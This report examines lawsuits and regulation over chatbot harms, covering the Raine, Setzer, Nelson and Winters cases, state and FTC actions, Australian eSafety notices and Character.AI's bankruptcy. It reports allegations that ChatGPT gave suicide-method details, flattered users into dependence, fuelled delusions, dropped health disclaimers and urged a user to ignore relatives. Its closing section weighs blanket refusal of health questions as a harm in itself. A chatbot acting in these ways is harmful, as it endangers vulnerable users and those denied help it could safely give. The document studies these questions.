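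A lawsuit can bring out evidence even before trial through discovery, in which each side must give the other relevant documents and answer questions under oath. The plaintiff's lawyers can ask for the full conversations, the model version that produced each reply, test results and warnings from staff. Incident databases contain almost none of this. However, judges often let companies keep sensitive records confidential, and a settlement can end the process before anything becomes public.

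### What an injured user must prove

The suits combine several legal claims. The details vary by state, but the main ones work roughly like this.

| Claim | What the user must prove | Typical allegation |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company did not take reasonable care, and this caused the injury | OpenAI released ChatGPT without enough safety testing |
| Defective design | The design was unreasonably dangerous and caused the injury, even if the company was careful | The chatbot flatters users and makes them dependent on it |
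| Failure to warn | The company gave no adequate warning of a risk it knew or should have known about, and a proper warning would have prevented the injury | Health disclaimers disappeared in later conversations |
| Unlicensed practice | The chatbot did work that the law reserves for licence holders, and this caused the injury | ChatGPT diagnosed an illness and recommended drugs |

Plaintiffs often argue that unlicensed practice is "negligence per se", meaning that breaking a safety law can count as carelessness in itself if the law was meant to prevent that kind of injury. They must still show that the breach caused the harm. A missing licence does not show that the advice was wrong, because an unlicensed adviser may give good advice.

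Causation is the hardest part of these lawsuits to prove. A user generally has to show that the chatbot more likely than not played a substantial part in the injury. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their claim that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off her anti-seizure drug. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, she cut her daily dose from 400 milligrams to zero. The parents will have to show that stopping the drug contributed to her death, and OpenAI could argue that she would have stopped it without ChatGPT's advice.

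The chain of causation is longer in suicide cases because the person's own act comes between the chatbot's advice and the death. Courts traditionally treated that act as independent, though many now ask whether the defendant could have foreseen it. Statistics may not help a family much. Suppose that among 100,000 vulnerable teenagers, 20 would die by suicide in a year without chatbots and 30 die with them. Chatbots have caused ten of the 30 deaths, but the chance that they caused any particular one is only one in three, so every family could lose. Deaths would have to exceed 40 before the odds favoured a family with no other evidence.

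Chat logs show what the teenager wrote and how the chatbot replied, so they can make an individual case much stronger than average. Juries have also accepted that online products can injure minors. Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026) describes March 2026 verdicts against social media companies in New Mexico and California.

### The Character.AI settlements

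Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after forming a romantic and sexual relationship with a Character.AI character. His mother's case, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, was the first wrongful-death suit over a chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of it proceed, deciding only that the claims could succeed if she proved the facts.

She never had to prove them, because in January 2026 Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, reportedly settled with five families. The companies did not disclose the terms. The families avoided years of litigation, and it would be unfair to expect them to continue for everyone else's benefit. But no court decided whether Character.AI's design was defective, and the public did not learn what was in the companies' internal records.

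### Raine and the coordinated cases

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025 over his suicide at age 16. According to their complaint, he first used ChatGPT for homework and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. They also allege that the chatbot gave him details about methods, only sometimes offered crisis resources, and advised him on hiding the marks of an earlier attempt (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

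More suits followed in November, including one by Alan Brooks, a Canadian who alleges that ChatGPT drew him into delusions although he had no history of mental illness. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI called the situations "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings.

In February 2026 a judge agreed to coordinate 12 cases in San Francisco and paused them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Not all the plaintiffs allege a death. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) cites a plaintiffs' motion that discusses eight of the cases, five of which concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48.

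In August 2026, a year after the Raines sued, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed four lead lawyers for the plaintiffs and warned them to avoid undue delay (MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026)). By then, OpenAI had retired GPT-4o, the model that many of the complaints focused on.

Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three more cases in October. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness. His father alleges that months of philosophical conversations with a chatbot convinced him that life was suffering. Such a case may involve no single reply that anyone would call dangerous, which makes both the fault and its effect harder to prove.

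### The medical advice cases

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old student, died in 2025 after combining kratom (a plant-based supplement), the anxiety drug Xanax and alcohol. His parents sued OpenAI in May 2026. According to Deseret News (2026), they allege that ChatGPT told him it was safe to take kratom and Xanax together and never encouraged him to get medical help. They want damages and a pause on ChatGPT Health. OpenAI replied that he had used an earlier version that is no longer available and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care.

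Two months later Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI over a near-fatal blood clot in his lungs. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* describes the suit as reportedly the first to allege harmful medical advice from a general-purpose chatbot, but the Nelson family had already made much the same allegation.

Winters alleges an unusually specific chain of events. He claims that from June 2024 ChatGPT diagnosed him with a nervous system disorder, wrote him a recovery plan, drew on his religious beliefs to win his trust, and repeatedly told him that symptoms such as dizziness and groin tenderness were not serious. He had the clot in July 2025. According to his complaint, his doctors blamed long periods of immobility from following the chatbot's advice. If they testify to that, he will have much better evidence of causation than most plaintiffs,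 though OpenAI can still look for other causes.

Winters brings eight claims, including one of negligence against OpenAI's chief executive personally. One of the eight claims relies on California's new rule against AI that implies it has a licence. That rule took effect in January 2026, about six months after his injury, so he may struggle to apply it to his own conversations. The state's older ban on practising medicine without a licence was already in force at the time. The court has added his case to the coordinated proceeding in San Francisco.

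In September 2026 another plaintiff alleged that ChatGPT broke California law by advising him on treatment for his mental health struggles, and that the advice led to a crisis (CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*). His case could test whether treatment-like mental health advice counts as unlicensed practice when the chatbot has not posed as a therapist. The Pennsylvania case against Character.AI does not raise that question because it concerns a false licence.

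### Disclaimers and user responsibility

OpenAI responds to the medical cases by saying that ChatGPT is not a doctor. A clear warning can defeat a failure-to-warn claim and can make it less reasonable for a user to rely on the advice. But a warning protects the company much less if the chatbot then acts like a doctor. EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* reports Winters's allegation that ChatGPT first told him to see a physician, then dropped the disclaimer and recommended specific drugs. He also alleges that it encouraged him to ignore friends and relatives who urged him to get care.

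Companies also blame users. In its November 2025 answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI attributed the harm to their son's misuse of ChatGPT and said that the chatbot had told him to seek help more than 100 times. If that count is right, it is a serious point in OpenAI's favour, but it also suggests that the system repeatedly detected danger. The parents can argue that a careful company would have responded differently much sooner.

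In California, a jury can divide the blame between the user and the company, so a lawsuit can succeed even if the user was partly responsible. If the jury valued a loss at $10 million and found the user 30 percent responsible, the company would pay $7 million. Jurors may judge a child, or an adult in a delusional state, less harshly than a healthy adult who ignored a clear warning.

A related defence is that nobody could have foreseen the harm. In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI says it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The argument will be harder to make about suicide or dependence. Winters points out that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-4o had discussed emotional overreliance before he was injured. Citing such reports against companies, however, gives them a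 reason to publish less about the risks they find.

### Free speech, platform immunity and defective software

Character.AI argued in *Garcia* that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's output. The judge let the company raise its users' rights but was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was protected speech. ArentFox Schiff says the ruling rejected both the free-speech defence and Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what other people post. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) says more narrowly that the judge left the speech question open, and it mentions no ruling on Section 230.

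Section 230 seems a poor fit for most chatbot advice, because the company's own model writes the reply. A company has a better argument for immunity when a user wrote the harmful material, such as the description of a Character.AI character. Plaintiffs try to avoid the Section 230 defense by suing over design features such as memory and flattery.

OpenAI also describes ChatGPT as a "software-based service", whereas strict liability for defective design applies to products. The *Garcia* judge treated Character.AI as a product for claims about its design features, but the San Francisco court does not have to follow her. Courts have also disagreed about whether social media platforms are products.

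Even if ChatGPT counts as a product, the plaintiffs may have to show that a safer design was feasible. National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that developers cannot explain precisely why a model chooses certain words. A chatbot developer may therefore have no faulty part to point to, unlike a car maker. Plaintiffs can still test whether another version, a filter or a shorter memory would have produced a safer reply to the same message, which doesn't require explaining every word.

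OpenAI's own updates could help plaintiffs show that a safer design was possible, since the company estimated that bad replies about suicide fell after it retrained GPT-5. Courts generally do not let plaintiffs use a later repair to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise be afraid to make repairs. California allows such evidence in strict product liability cases, so whether a jury hears about OpenAI's improvements may depend on whether the court treats the chatbot as a product or a service.

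### Did the suits change the chatbots?

Several safety changes came soon after legal action.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Setzer's mother sues Character.AI, which announces more safety staff |
| April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws its sycophantic GPT-4o update |
| August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI |
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls; the US Federal Trade Commission opens an inquiry into companion chatbots |
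| 3 October 2025 | OpenAI releases its retrained GPT-5 |
| 16 October 2025 | Australia sends compulsory notices to four companion services |
| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI announces an end to open-ended chat for under-18s |
| November 2025 | More users and families sue OpenAI |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google settle with five families; OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health |
| 5 May 2026 | OpenAI announces a model with better health answers |
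| 12 May 2026 | Nelson's parents sue OpenAI |
| July 2026 | Winters sues OpenAI |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens |

The strongest evidence that outside pressure led a company to change its chatbot is Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for minors. The decision addressed the harm the families alleged, and it took the product's main feature away from some of its keenest users, which a company is unlikely to do without pressure. But the families' suits, the US inquiry and the Australian notices were all under way at the time, so it is impossible to tell from the dates which mattered most.

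OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued. The suit probably affected at least the timing, though OpenAI may have begun the work earlier. But the company withdrew the sycophantic update four months before the Raine suit, and announced its improved health model a week before Nelson's parents sued. It credited the model with a 71 percent reduction in factual problems with health answers, after more than 260 physicians reviewed over 700,000 replies. The Nelson suit could not have prompted that work, although the earlier suits may have encouraged it.

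Coincidences are also likely when both suits and updates are frequent. If a company announced safety changes at random, averaging one a month, the chance of at least one in the month after any given suit would be 63 percent. Internal messages would be much better evidence than timing. An email telling engineers to finish a feature because of a lawsuit would prove the connection, and the San Francisco plaintiffs may be able to obtain such messages through discovery.

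### State attorneys general

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated complaints. Florida had sued in June, so courts in nine states will consider many of the same claims. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the main charge is deception. The states allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe and trustworthy when the chatbot was giving dangerous medical advice, encouraging delusions and failing to discourage suicide.

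A deception case can avoid the hardest problems of proving causation, because an attorney general usually has to show that a company's claim was likely to mislead consumers, without proving that it led to a particular death. Internal test results could be decisive if they contradicted what the company told parents.

But as with a ban on false licence claims, a company can comply without making its chatbot's advice any safer, so the states would also need to negotiate changes to the product. They have some experience of this, having reached a large settlement with Meta in August over teenagers' use of social media.

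### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US consumer-protection law. In September 2025, it used its power to study an industry and required seven companies to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. The FTC can publish a report from such a study, but the study is not an accusation that anyone broke the law.

In October 2026 the FTC went further and sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), which relays Curi's reporting from an unnamed source, describes each subpoena as more than 50 pages long and covering safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. On 26 October the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and Anthropic has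 said the investigation could lead to changes in how it designs its models (Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

A subpoena gathers evidence and is not a finding of wrongdoing. The investigation may also have little to do with health advice, since the incidents behind it include AI agents that misbehaved during tests. It matters here because companies often settle with the FTC by accepting a 20-year order that requires regular outside assessments, with penalties for breaches. Such an order could cover every new version of a chatbot, which a single award of damages cannot do.

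### Australia's compulsory notices

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, obtained changes without suing anyone. On 16 October 2025 it sent legal notices to Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI, four companion services popular with Australian children. The companies had to answer detailed questions about the safeguards they had in place between July and September that year.

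eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reports that Chai and Nomi did not direct users to help when they detected messages about self-harm, and that Chub AI neither looked for such messages nor directed users to help. Nomi and Chub AI had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation. Character.AI did direct users to help, and over a three-month period it confirmed 642 user reports about self-harm as breaches of its rules. Chai confirmed 28 and Nomi two. These figures probably reflect the size of each service and how carefully it checked for breaches, so a low number does not show that a service is safe.

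Chub AI withdrew from Australia after the regulator contacted it. The other companies described changes they had made or planned. Nomi reported better detection of self-harm material, Chai began redirecting some harmful prompts and upgraded its reporting system, and Character.AI listed its limits on open-ended chat. The regulator had asked each company directly about these safeguards, so the link between pressure and change is clearer than it is for most of the lawsuits. But the companies reported the changes themselves, and the regulator would have to send the same questions again or test the apps to confirm them.

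Requiring companies to answer questions is quick and cheap, and no user has to have been injured first. The answers can also reveal that a company has never looked for a problem. But this approach has limited reach, since Australians lost access to Chub AI while people elsewhere could keep using it unchanged.

### The Character.AI bankruptcy

Suing works only if the defendant can pay and is still running the product when the case ends. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 with more than $50 million in debt. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company blamed high development costs. How much the lawsuits contributed is unclear.

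With their suits on hold, injured users have to claim a share of whatever the company has left, alongside lenders and suppliers. Lenders with a right to particular assets are paid first. The winning bid for the chatbot includes $24.7 million in cash (The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026)), and Disney is to pay $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and certain legal claims. Together, these sums are less than the company's debts, even before bankruptcy costs are deducted.

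The company is trying to sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the court agrees, a family that the company harmed will generally have to seek payment from the sale proceeds, while the buyer receives the app and its models. This makes sense for creditors, because nobody would pay much for a business with unlimited old lawsuits attached. But it also means that the app's new owner generally won't carry the liability that was supposed to make someone correct it.

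The buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, was formed on 13 November. Character.AI tried to keep the buyer's backer secret until the judge required the name, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). By then, 42 attorneys general had moved to block the sale. They say Character.AI's data includes conversations from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors.

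Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that an earlier version of the deal depended on moving users' chats without asking them again, and that the privacy promises would have ended once the sale closed. The company now says it will not transfer the accounts and data of under-18s. That would protect many children's privacy if the company has correctly identified which users are under 18.

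The new owner can still be sued over harm after the sale. It may find it hard to claim it didn't know about the risk, because the press has covered the earlier deaths widely. But the next family will have to bring a new case, against a company formed in November that may own little besides the chatbot. The proposed AI licences that require malpractice insurance would partly address this problem. Suing a wealthier company that helped build the product, as the families did with Google, can also help.

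### Safer advice or more refusals

Supporters of liability argue that it makes companies pay for harm they would otherwise ignore. Unlike a licensing rule, liability does not require anyone to predict which kind of advice will turn out to be dangerous.

The opposing worry is that companies will protect themselves from lawsuits by making their chatbots refuse to discuss health. A user who follows bad advice can show a jury the transcript, but would find it hard to sue over a refusal. Someone who stays home with chest pain after a chatbot turns them away may never know that a better answer would have helped.

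Suppose a million people ask a chatbot about worrying symptoms, and its advice gets 300 of them to hospital in time but seriously harms 100 others. If the company blocks all such questions, it removes the risk of 100 lawsuits, but 200 more people come to serious harm overall. These figures are invented, and if the chatbot harmed more people than it helped, blocking would reduce overall harm. Blocking lowers the company's legal risk in both cases.

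Some of Winters's requests could have this effect. He wants the court to order fixed refusals for diagnosis and treatment, and to have conversations end automatically in medical emergencies. Ending the conversation might push someone with a blood clot to call an ambulance, but it could be disastrous for a suicidal user who has told nobody else. He also asks for prominent safety warnings and for ChatGPT Health to be paused until independent auditors have examined it. These requests would be easier to reconcile with good care.

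OpenAI has not retreated from health advice so far. It already faced several wrongful-death suits when it launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and it has continued to train its models on health questions. This is some evidence against the fear that lawsuits will lead chatbots to refuse health questions en masse. But no jury has yet ordered OpenAI to pay for bad medical advice, and a smaller company might react differently to a large verdict.

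Medical malpractice law reduces the problem by holding doctors responsible for abandoning patients as well as for treating them badly. Courts could similarly treat a chatbot's reply as reasonable care if it asks about danger signs and sends the user to the right place. Any order to change a chatbot should require tests of how often it gives dangerous advice and how often it turns away someone it could safely have helped.
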